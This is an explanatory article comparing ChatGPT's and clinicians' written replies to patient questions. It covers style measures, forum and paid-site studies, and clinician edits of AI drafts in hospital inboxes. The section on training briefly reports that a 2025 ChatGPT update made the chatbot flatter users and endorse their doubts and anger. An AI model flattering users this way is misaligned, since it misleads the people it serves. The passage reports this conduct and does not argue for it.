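# How ChatGPT's replies to patient questions differ from doctors' replies, and whether the difference can be detected

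## What is being compared, and how style is measured

Since 2023, researchers have been comparing how clinicians, such as doctors and nurses, and language models reply in writing to the same patient questions. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes its answers word by word. Many of the studies use ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Patients were sending far more electronic messages after the COVID-19 pandemic, so Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) asked whether a chatbot could help answer them in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. In later work, researchers look more closely at the writing itself, examining how long replies are, how warm they are, how certain they sound, and how often they tell the patient to see a clinician.

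The comparison looks simple, but "the doctor" is a different sort of person from one study to the next.

### Where the clinicians' replies come from

Ayers and colleagues took the doctors' replies from r/AskDocs, a section of Reddit where anyone can post a medical question, which had about 474,000 members at the time. Volunteers write the answers, and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are health professionals. The replies average 52 words and show how doctors write as unpaid volunteers who cannot open the patient's chart and have usually never met the patient.

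Two sites where patients pay for consultations, iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, supplied the 257,454 English consultations in *MedDialog* (2020), a public dataset. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions from iCliniq. The physicians' replies averaged 193.5 words, nearly four times the r/AskDocs figure. Payment can change how doctors answer even within one site. *The Impact of Monetary Incentives on Physician Prosocial Behavior* reports that on the Chinese platform Haodf, patients in free consultations got slow and limited replies, while paying patients could talk to the physician at once. Payment may not explain the whole gap between r/AskDocs and iCliniq, since the questions and the doctors differ too.

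A hospital message portal is a secure messaging service attached to the patient's electronic record, so the clinician can look things up, and the message is often one step in a treatment already under way. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) sorted portal replies from a large US academic hospital into eight themes. Some of these have little place on a forum: arranging a blood test, explaining clinic policy, and promising to get in touch when the results arrive. In one sample, real replies from 196 clinicians averaged 55 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 78. A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests many very short replies and a few long ones.

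Workload is the obvious reason for the brevity, but it cannot be the only one. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 366 studies and found heavy message volume and after-hours work among the persistent complaints. Seegmiller and colleagues also paid four clinicians to answer 300 portal messages without the usual time pressure, using the eight themes as a guide, and those replies averaged 53 words. The sample is small, but clinicians seem to think a portal message should be short.

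The person who replies through a patient portal is not always a doctor. *A Retrospective Analysis of Provider-to-Patient Secure Messages* found signs that another provider had taken part in 24% of nurses' replies in primary care and 43% in specialty practice. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) deliberately included physicians, nurses and frontline staff, because all three answer patients at many institutions. The clinicians' replies in that study averaged 65 words.

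These differences matter for the best-known finding in the field, that chatbots write longer replies than doctors. The chatbot replies that Ayers and colleagues collected averaged 211 words, which is four times the length of the forum doctors' replies but hardly more than iCliniq's physicians wrote in answer to a different set of questions.

### How training could shape a chatbot's style

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it described how it had trained the chatbot (OpenAI, 2022). It started with a model that had learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Human trainers then wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, trainers ranked several answers to the same message. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher.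 If the trainers who rank answers prefer some feature of style, the chatbot will tend to pick it up.

There is good evidence that training contributed to the length of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI called the first ChatGPT "often excessively verbose" and partly blamed trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that gains in reward during training on human preferences came largely from longer output, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. Training seems to have contributed to agreeableness too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and thought these had probably amplified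 the problem.

Caution is harder to explain this way, because raters seem to dislike it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found a bias against wording that expresses uncertainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Developers also train for safety, and if chatbots are careful with patients, for example by advising them to see a doctor, that may be the reason, even though the ratings discourage uncertain wording. The account of length also needs updating. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise wordy answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

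This explanation is plausible, but the comparisons with doctors do not test it because they examine only the finished replies. A test would involve training two versions of the same model, each on a different set of ratings, and asking both the same patients' questions.

### The measures

**Word count** needs no explanation. **Reading grade** is the US school grade that a reader needs in order to follow a text. The usual formula is Flesch-Kincaid:

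grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Take two invented replies about a twisted ankle. The first is in the manner of a busy clinician: "This is probably a mild ankle sprain. Rest it for two days and take ibuprofen with food. Call the office if the swelling gets worse." It has 25 words, 3 sentences and 33 syllables, which makes 8.33 words per sentence and 1.32 syllables per word:

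0.39 × 8.33 + 11.8 × 1.32 − 15.59 = 3.2

The second is more like a chatbot's: "I'm sorry to hear about your ankle injury and the pain it is causing. Although these symptoms may suggest a minor sprain, it is important to consult a medical professional if the swelling increases." That is 34 words, 2 sentences and 55 syllables, or 17 words per sentence and 1.62 syllables per word:

0.39 × 17 + 11.8 × 1.62 − 15.59 = 10.1

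About half of the seven-grade gap comes from longer sentences and half from longer words. Burns and colleagues cite American Medical Association advice to write patient materials at or below sixth-grade level. The formula doesn't measure whether a reply's advice is right, or whether a reader knows a word like "ibuprofen", whose four syllables raise the grade. Small edits to a short text can also noticeably change the grade. Replacing the "and" in the clinician's second sentence with a full stop lowers it from 3.2 to 2.5. Clinicians' replies are often this short, so an average over many of them is more informative than any single grade.

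**Lexical diversity** is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, but longer texts score lower because they repeat more words. Small and colleagues used a version designed to be unaffected by length. It counts the average number of words before the share of different words falls below a set level.

**Sentiment** is the emotional tone of a text. Small and colleagues used software that scores polarity from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and subjectivity from 0 to 1. Such software relies on word lists, which are a poor fit for medicine. If the list marks "positive" as a pleasant word, "your biopsy was positive" counts as good news. Burns and colleagues instead had two people label sentences as neutral or as one of six emotions. This is better but still involves judgement. Their codebook gives "COVID-19 can be lethal"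 as an example of fear, but a doctor might well mean it as a plain fact.

**Hedge density** is how often a text uses words that mark a statement as uncertain. *The Clinical Fingerprint* (Ayadi, 2026) reports the share of sentences that contain at least one such word, such as "likely", "might", "possible", "suggests", "could", "may" or "appears to". The other common measure is hedges per 100 words. In the chatbot-style reply above, one of the two sentences contains a hedge (50%), and there are two hedges ("may" and "suggest") in 34 words, or 5.9 per 100. In the clinician-style reply, the figures are 33% of sentences and 4 per 100 words if "probably" counts as a hedge. If only Ayadi's seven examples count, both clinician figures are zero. Neither measure shows whether the uncertainty is justified, which is a matter of calibration, the match between how certain replies sound and how often they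 are right.

**Perplexity** measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and some software for detecting machine-written text uses it. The model assigns each word or piece of a word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. Suppose three words in a row have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been chosen from four equally likely options. Low perplexity means predictable wording. The value depends on which model is used to calculate it.

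**Cohen's d** measures the size of a difference between two groups by dividing the difference between their means by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It is one of several standardized mean differences, which Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) used in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* to compare empathy scores from different scales. A difference can be statistically significant without being large. In the data of Burns and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies were significantly longer than the physicians' and significantly harder to read. Calculated from the means and standard deviations, d is about 2.5 for word count, a very large difference, but only about 0.3 for reading grade, where the two groups mostly overlap.

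### Hedge, disclaimer and referral

Studies often run together three things that can all pass for caution.

- A hedge marks a statement as uncertain: "This rash may be eczema."
- A disclaimer is about the writer's standing: "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice."
- A referral is advice to see, call or consult a health professional: "Please show this rash to a dermatologist this week."

A reply can refer a patient without hedging, as in "Go to the emergency room now," which is forceful advice. Doctors often hedge and refer, but they have no reason to deny being doctors, so counting disclaimers together with hedges and referrals will make chatbots look more cautious about the medicine itself than they are. Burns and colleagues count a disclaimer only when a reply states outright that the writer is not a medical professional, that the information is not medical advice, or that an AI cannot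 give such advice. Telling the patient to see a doctor does not count.

### Three choices that shape every result

The first question is whose replies represent doctors. Studies take replies from forums, paid sites or portals, and they also differ in how many doctors answer each question. The studies by Ayers, Burns and Ayadi compare the machine's reply to each question with one clinician's, so one person's habits are taken to represent the profession's. Ayadi also treats the clinician's reply as correct, and counts a model's reply as a safety violation if it contradicts the clinician's. Seegmiller and colleagues, by contrast, collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages to see how well one clinician's answer predicts another's.

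The studies also differ in which model they tested and what instructions it received. Burns and colleagues put the same 100 questions to two chatbots in May 2025, with default settings and no special instructions. Google's Gemini averaged 889 words and ChatGPT 477, a wider gap than the one between ChatGPT and the physicians. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German study from 2023, ended each question with a request to write the response as if the model were a physician. Small and colleagues studied drafts that GPT-4 wrote using a software vendor's prompts, which varied with the type of message and supplied details from the patient's record. Ayadi tested only small open models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and no version of ChatGPT. A finding about "AI style" from any one of these studies may not apply to the others.

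Researchers also removed some material before comparing the replies. To keep raters from guessing who wrote what, Ayers and colleagues removed statements such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and the German researchers cut "I am not a physician". This is sensible for a blind test, but the edited replies can't be used to measure how often ChatGPT gives such disclaimers. Burns and colleagues removed greetings from the physicians' replies before measuring emotion, which may have made the doctors seem slightly less warm. Ayadi excluded physicians' replies of fewer than 15 words, which removed the tersest replies from a study of how directly doctors write. Small and colleagues discarded whole exchanges in which knowing the patient's record matters most. For their first survey, they excluded 53 of the 112 patient messages they reviewed because a rater would have needed outside facts, such as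 laboratory values or medication names, to judge the answer.

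## Replies on a public forum: length, empathy and structure

Much of the later research repeats, reuses or disputes the study that Ayers and colleagues published in April 2023. They tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, so their scores are out of date. Their 195 pairs of replies are still useful, because other researchers have reanalyzed them to work out what the raters liked.

### The 2023 study

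Ayers and colleagues randomly selected 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, each made up of a question from October 2022 and the first answer from a verified physician. The questions averaged 180 words. On December 22 and 23, 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers entered each question into a new ChatGPT session and saved the reply. Three health professionals from a team of five then read each question with both replies, in random order and without the authors' names. They picked the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for "empathy or bedside manner", for a total of 585 evaluations.

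The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. Its replies averaged 4.13 for quality, slightly above "good", while the physicians' averaged 3.26, slightly above "acceptable". For empathy, the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15, close to "slightly empathetic" (2). Raters scored 27.2% of the physicians' replies below "acceptable" for quality, compared with 2.6% of the chatbot's.

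In the paper, 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies scored 4 or more for empathy, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies, a ratio of 9.8. The ratio is this large because hardly any physicians' replies reached the cutoff. The average scores differed by 1.5 points, and the ratio does not mean that ChatGPT was ten times as empathetic.

The chatbot's replies were also much longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52, with little overlap. The middle half of the physicians' replies ran from 17 to 62 words, and the middle half of the chatbot's from 168 to 245.

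### The swallowed toothpick

One forum user had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. The physician answered in 56 words. The physician wrote that after two to six hours the toothpick has probably reached the intestines, where it is hard to retrieve, and that many people swallow toothpicks and even razor blades without trouble. The physician advised going to an emergency room and mentioning the toothpick if a stomach ache developed, but said that for now "they won't be doing much."

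ChatGPT's reply was about 190 words long. It began by calling the worry natural and serious harm "highly unlikely". It then explained that wood is not toxic, and that a toothpick can stick in the throat or puncture the gut, though a dull one only 2 cm long probably won't. It listed abdominal pain, difficulty swallowing and vomiting as reasons to contact a health care provider, and advised removing foreign objects from food before eating. It ended by saying that feeling paranoid was understandable and repeating that serious harm was highly unlikely.

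All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply. They gave it 4.67 for quality and 4.33 for empathy, against 3.33 and 2.00 for the physician's. Their preference is easy to understand, because the patient was afraid of dying and ChatGPT's reply addressed that fear directly and listed more warning signs. But some of the extra length is padding. The reply repeats its reassurance, and its advice about checking food is of little use to someone who has already swallowed the toothpick. Only the physician's reply includes the practical instruction to tell the emergency staff about the toothpick.

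In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* (2023), James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, considered the physician's answer in this exchange more accurate, because ChatGPT told a patient without symptoms that it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. The physician said only that it had probably reached the intestines.

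The raters did not always prefer ChatGPT. In one of the six exchanges that Ayers and colleagues printed, about a cough that had lasted three to four weeks, two of the three raters preferred the physician's reply. The physician suggested a specific decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health care provider. In an exchange about a head injury, all three raters chose ChatGPT's reply even though the physician's had the higher average for quality, so the overall preference evidently depended on more than the information.

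### The raters and the volunteers

All five raters were authors of the study, and one also advised a company that makes health care chatbots, according to the conflict-of-interest statement of Ayers and colleagues. Blinding should have protected the result from bias, but Davenport thought that length and style must have revealed who wrote each reply, and Robert Shmerling makes a similar point in Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* This objection is somewhat weaker now that people with no connection to the study have also given the chatbot's replies higher scores.

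The raters did not check facts separately. According to the first published version of the paper, they "did not assess the chatbot responses for accuracy or fabricated information". The current version adds that they considered accuracy as part of the quality score. A quality score of 4.13 therefore reflects clinicians' overall impressions and does not measure how often the answers were correct.

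Tone may also have affected the quality scores. The correlation between quality and empathy was 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for the chatbot's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Raters may have thought better of the information when the tone was kind, or doctors who took care over the information may also have taken care over the tone.

The doctors were volunteers on a public site and had little reason to put more effort into their replies. Davenport noted that in the printed examples they made no attempt at empathy, knowing that anyone could read their answers, whereas ChatGPT is built for a conversation with one person. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, added that some of the doctors may not have been native English speakers, which could have lowered their scores for both quality and empathy. If so,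 part of the gap between their scores and ChatGPT's reflects which doctors answer questions on Reddit.

### How much of the result is length?

Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh, another expert who commented for the Science Media Centre, raised what is probably the most important objection. Unless a study controls for length, nobody can know whether the raters judged the content or the "verbose and flowery" style.

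Ayers and colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the analysis with only the physicians' longer replies. When the physician's reply was longer than the median, preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4%. For the longest quarter of physicians' replies, it fell to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%).

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the longest quarter of the physicians' replies starts at 62 words. Since all the physicians' replies averaged 52 words, the longest quarter can't have averaged more than about 175, and the true figure was probably lower. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, so they were still longer on average than the physicians' replies used in the check. But a doctor who writes 150 words has probably also thought harder about the question, so length may not explain the whole drop.

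A better test is to limit the length of the chatbot's replies. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots deemed 'empathetic' to cancer patients* describes a study that did this with 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs. The researchers told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies, and oncology specialists still rated all three higher than the physicians for quality. The chatbots also scored higher for empathy, according to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025). Chen, the first author of the cancer study, told The Hospitalist that some physicians had put in much more time and effort than others, while the chatbots were more consistent. The lengths matched only on average, so a physician's 20-word reply could still be compared with a chatbot's 125-word reply.

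Length does seem to contribute to ChatGPT's higher empathy ratings. Howcroft and colleagues describe a small study of questions about breast reconstruction in which ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of surgeons and other providers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for brief replies, the difference was no longer significant. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also reports that longer replies tend to be rated as more compassionate.

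However, extra length may add little once a reply is already long. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, readers were more satisfied with clinicians' replies the longer they were, but those replies averaged only 254 characters. The AI replies, which averaged 1,471 characters, showed no such pattern.

These results suggest that length explains only part of the forum result. The cancer study is the best evidence that something besides length contributed.

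### Thirteen features in 65 pairs

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) examines a random sample of 65 of the original pairs to find out what else the raters might have responded to. The sample leaves out replies that asked the patient for more information. The paper is from December 2025, but ChatGPT's replies are from December 2022.

Eleven trained undergraduates scored the replies for 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), with five or six scoring each reply. They did not know who had written the replies, and their training never mentioned AI. In the table, a positive d means ChatGPT's replies had more of the feature. The replies come in pairs, so d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

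| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation of emotion, or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
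| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The largest difference was that doctors' replies seemed more hurried than ChatGPT's. The next largest was that ChatGPT showed more signs of attention, such as picking up details that the patient had mentioned. It also did more to encourage follow-up and gave more structured replies, with step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do. ChatGPT used more sympathetic phrases too, such as "It's understandable that you're feeling anxious", but the gaps for validation, praise and reassurance were among the smaller ones. ChatGPT seems to have come across as caring largely because its replies read as though someone had taken time over them.

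Length also complicates this comparison, because Ruben and colleagues told the coders to consider how often a feature occurred as well as how strong it was, and a 211-word reply has room for more of almost everything. But length can't easily explain the results for the two features at the bottom of the table. ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long as the physicians', yet they contained no more jargon and less directive language.

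In one exchange from the original study, the physician answered more directly than ChatGPT. A patient with a hard lump on the penis asked whether to go to an emergency department, go to a walk-in centre or make an appointment. The physician wrote that it was not an emergency and told the patient to take the first available appointment with a primary care doctor. ChatGPT explained when a walk-in clinic, an emergency department or waiting until Monday would be reasonable, but did not choose between them. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply and gave it the maximum quality score of 5.00.

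Ruben and colleagues also tested whether the features predicted how empathetic lay readers found each reply. The features, grouped into broader components, accounted for 62% of the variation in readers' empathy scores for physicians' replies, but only 22% for ChatGPT's. Physicians who wrote warmly and structured their replies clearly scored higher for empathy.

Some physicians on the forum wrote long, empathetic replies, which averages over the whole forum don't show. One patient, aged 28, feared a narrowing of the aorta and had read that people with the untreated condition live to 35 on average. The physician wrote about 300 words, more than ChatGPT did, and explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment. "YOU are not a statistic," the physician added. ChatGPT's reply defined the condition and advised the patient to follow the cardiologist's recommendations, but did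 not address the figure of 35.

### The believed author and the real author

Ruben and colleagues then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the text from the effect of its supposed author. They recruited 2,484 people in the United States through two online platforms and kept the 1,454 who passed checks of attention and memory. Each person read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers varied two things at random: whether ChatGPT or a physician had really written the reply, and whether the reader was told that it came from a chatbot or a physician. This is a 2 × 2 design, with four groups and these average scores for empathy:

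| | ChatGPT wrote it | A physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers told "chatbot" | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Readers told "physician" | 3.65 | 2.58 |

Scores depended on both who wrote a reply and who readers thought had written it. ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than physicians' replies, regardless of who readers thought had written them. Believing that a physician had written the reply raised the score by 0.35 for ChatGPT's replies and 0.25 for physicians' replies, with no sign that the label mattered more for one kind than the other. The highest scores went to ChatGPT's replies that readers thought a physician had written. When both kinds were labelled correctly, ChatGPT's replies scored 3.30 and physicians' replies scored 2.58.

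Ratings of quality, trust, liking and overall goodness followed the same pattern. The label mattered relatively more for trust. Believing that a physician wrote the reply added 0.36 to the trust rating, compared with 0.82 when ChatGPT had actually written it.

This is relevant to the complaint about blinding in the 2023 study. If those raters recognised the chatbot and reacted as these readers did, they would have given it lower scores, and the true preference for its replies would be stronger than 78.6%. But the raters were clinicians studying a chatbot, and they may have favoured it instead.

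The estimate for the believed author is somewhat less reliable than the one for the real author. Among the people who stayed in the analysis, 978 had been told the author was a physician and only 476 had been told it was a chatbot. If the checks removed more people from one group than the other, the remaining groups may differ in more than the label.

Other experiments disagree about how much labelling a reply as AI-written lowers people's opinion of it. Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved. Richter and colleagues, by contrast, describe four experiments in which people found AI messages more compassionate than those of expert human counsellors even when they knew which were which. Patients may also mind the use of AI more in a message that seems to come from their own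 doctor than in a stranger's reply online.

### Other doctors, other raters

Since the forum's volunteers are such an unusual group, it matters what happens when the doctors have more reason to write a full answer.

In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 239 questions about autism from 100 patients on DXY, a Chinese site where patients pay for consultations. They kept the spelling mistakes and dialect, and put the questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4) and ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Three senior physicians, who also co-wrote the paper, judged the replies without knowing their sources. They preferred the physician's reply in 46.9% of 717 evaluations, ChatGPT's in 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's in 18.3%. The physicians' replies also scored higher than ChatGPT's for usefulness (3.54 against 3.40), though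 the two did not differ significantly in correctness. ChatGPT scored higher than the physicians for empathy (3.64 against 3.13).

He and colleagues suggest that payment made the doctors more diligent. They also note that many questions called for local knowledge, such as which specialist to see or which Chinese book on autism to read, and that the physicians did better when a patient had misstated the condition. The study's design can't separate these explanations. It also compared a physician's reply with replies from two chatbots, which together won 53.1% of the votes, so a direct comparison of the physicians and ChatGPT might have been closer.

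In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025), a German study of bariatric (weight-loss) surgery, two experts in the field and GPT-4o answered 200 real questions. The experts timed themselves and wrote their answers for the study rather than for a forum or as ordinary clinical messages. In a survey of 189 patients, 64.9% preferred the model's replies, 18.5% preferred the physicians', and the rest rated them equally.

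The detailed scores help explain the preference. Patients rated the model's replies much higher than the physicians' for completeness (4.5 against 3.4), but only slightly higher for clarity (4.8 against 4.6). They also rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal, giving the model's replies 3.4, a little too long, and the physicians' 2.4, somewhat too short. The model's replies averaged 607 characters and the physicians' averaged 263.

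| Study | Who the doctors were | Who judged | Empathy, ChatGPT or GPT-4o / physicians | Preferred the model / the physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Forum volunteers | Clinicians | 3.65 / 2.15 | 78.6% / 21.4% |
| He and colleagues | Doctors on a paid site | Clinicians | 3.64 / 3.13 | 34.9% / 46.9% |
| Vedder and colleagues | Experts writing for the study | Patients | 4.1 / 3.2 | 64.9% / 18.5% |

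The scores come from different raters and different questions, so comparisons across rows are only rough. ChatGPT's empathy score is nearly the same on the forum and the paid site, but the physicians' score is a whole point higher on the paid site, as one would expect if the forum study had picked unusually curt doctors.

ChatGPT led on empathy in all three studies, including the one in which the physicians' replies were preferred overall. It also wrote more than the doctors on the forum, in the bariatric study and on iCliniq, even though iCliniq's physicians were much wordier. Overall preference was less consistent, and seems to depend on what the doctors knew and how much trouble they took. Ruben and colleagues measured structure, listening and encouragement to follow up only in forum replies, so their results can't show whether the same gaps would appear with doctors who had time or were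 paid.

Two reviews pool the results on empathy. In July 2026, Richter and colleagues found ten studies of language models in communication with patients. They combined the empathy scores from four of them, including the study by He and colleagues but not the one by Ayers and colleagues. The pooled standardized mean difference was 1.02 in favour of the models (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). None of the ten studies was a randomized trial, and the models were GPT-4 or older where the version is known.

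The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Howcroft and colleagues calculated effects of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 for three of the same four studies, and the fourth found essentially no difference. A simple average of the four is about 0.6, well below 1.02. The gap may be because Richter and colleagues had to estimate some of the measures of spread. Howcroft and colleagues' larger pool of 13 studies gives 0.87, which they translate into a 73% chance that a reader would find ChatGPT's reply more empathetic than a health professional's.

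Individual results in that pool range from −0.99 to 2.08. The forum study's result, the best known in the field, is near the top at 1.91. At the other end is a dermatology study in which the doctors scored higher. Health professionals saw no clear difference in empathy in the intensive-care study *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026). Of the empathy scores for physicians' explanations of end-of-life care, 43.0% were 4 or higher, compared with 42.1% for the AI's.

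The fourth study in Richter and colleagues' pool suggests that how ChatGPT compares with doctors also depends on whether the exchange is a single reply or a conversation. On questions about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and gastroenterologists scored almost the same for empathy, 3.98 and 3.95. But in excerpts from consultations where patient and doctor had written back and forth, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors and worse overall. The forum study could not have detected this because it compared only single replies to single questions.

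## Drafts in hospital inboxes: what clinicians keep and change

In the forum studies, ChatGPT and the physician each wrote a whole reply. In hospitals, a language model usually drafts the reply and a clinician edits, sends or discards it, so what the patient reads depends on the clinician's edits as well as the model's writing.

Hospitals turned to drafts because clinicians could not keep up with their messages. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Office visits rose too, so the messages don't seem to be replacing appointments.

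### How a draft reaches the clinician

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at UC San Diego Health, which was among the first health systems to try drafts inside the patient's electronic record. When a patient wrote about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general medical question, software from Epic, which sells electronic record systems, used GPT-4 to draft a reply. This usually took about a minute. If it took more than four, the physician saw the message without a draft.

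The physician could then click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". By default, the finished message included a note that software had generated part of it and that the named physician had reviewed and edited it.

The model receives only part of the patient's record. In the New York system that Small and colleagues studied, the prompt for a message about laboratory results included recent test results, and the prompt for a refill request included the current medication list.

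### The drafts before anyone edits them

Small and colleagues collected drafts during a trial period when the software was writing them but clinicians could not yet see them, so the clinicians wrote their replies without the drafts. The researchers compared 117 of these replies with 126 drafts. In the table, P is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05.

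| Measure | Clinicians | GPT-4 drafts | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 65.4 | 90.5 | 0.07 |
| Lexical diversity | 95.4 | 125.2 | 0.002 |
| Reading grade | 6.5 | 8.1 | <0.001 |
| Positivity (−1 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Subjectivity (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.54 | <0.001 |
| Positive emotion words, % of all words | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

The drafts had a more varied vocabulary, were written about one and a half grade levels higher, and were more subjective. They may also have been more positive, but the evidence is mixed. They scored significantly higher on software that rates overall tone, but did not use significantly more positive emotion words.

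The drafts were 38% longer, a difference that Small and colleagues report as not statistically significant. But a standard t test on the published means and standard deviations gives a P value below 0.01, even with a generous correction for the number of comparisons, so the difference may well be real.

Either way, the gap in length is far smaller than the fourfold gap on the forum, mainly because the drafts were less than half as long as ChatGPT's forum replies. Clinicians' replies were only slightly longer in the hospital than on the forum. The drafts came from a newer model, GPT-4, which used a vendor's prompts and answered different questions, so the study can't show which of these differences mattered most. But prompts can include length limits. The one in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* gave GPT-3.5 a preferred limit of 150 characters, or about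 25 words.

Sixteen primary care physicians rated the replies without knowing who had written them. They scored the drafts higher than the clinicians' replies for communication (3.70 against 3.38 out of 5) but not significantly higher for information (3.53 against 3.41). They would rather have started from the draft than from a blank page 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the clinician's reply. They often objected to the tone of clinicians' replies that they scored low for communication (45%, compared with 11% for drafts) and to the wordiness of low-scoring drafts (48%, compared with 18% for clinicians' replies).

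These ratings are unreliable. Only 16 of the 1,189 physicians on the mailing list took part, and two physicians who rated the same reply hardly agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.11 for information and 0.01 for whether they could use the reply.

### Answers where a clinician would ask a question

A draft can be the right length and still take the wrong approach. Seegmiller and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in clinicians' replies and models' drafts into their eight themes. The drafts in this comparison came from three small open models without special instructions.

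| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% |
| Logistics | 56% | 59% |
| Care coordination | 45% | 78% |
| Plans in case things change | 22% | 18% |

About a third of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms. The models almost never did, and instead went straight to explaining the problem and recommending treatment. The clinicians' empathy figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday messages, because two of the three sets of replies came from paid clinicians who had the themes as a guide.

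Dartmouth's press release about this research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the medication might call for a change in diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much a clinician would have to edit. For each sentence in a clinician's own reply, their software looked for matching content in the draft. Anything missing from the draft counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and anything extra counted as a deletion. The best drafts came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, when its prompt explained the eight themes. They covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but the clinician would keep only 20% of their content. The researchers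 put the overall saving in edits at about 26%.

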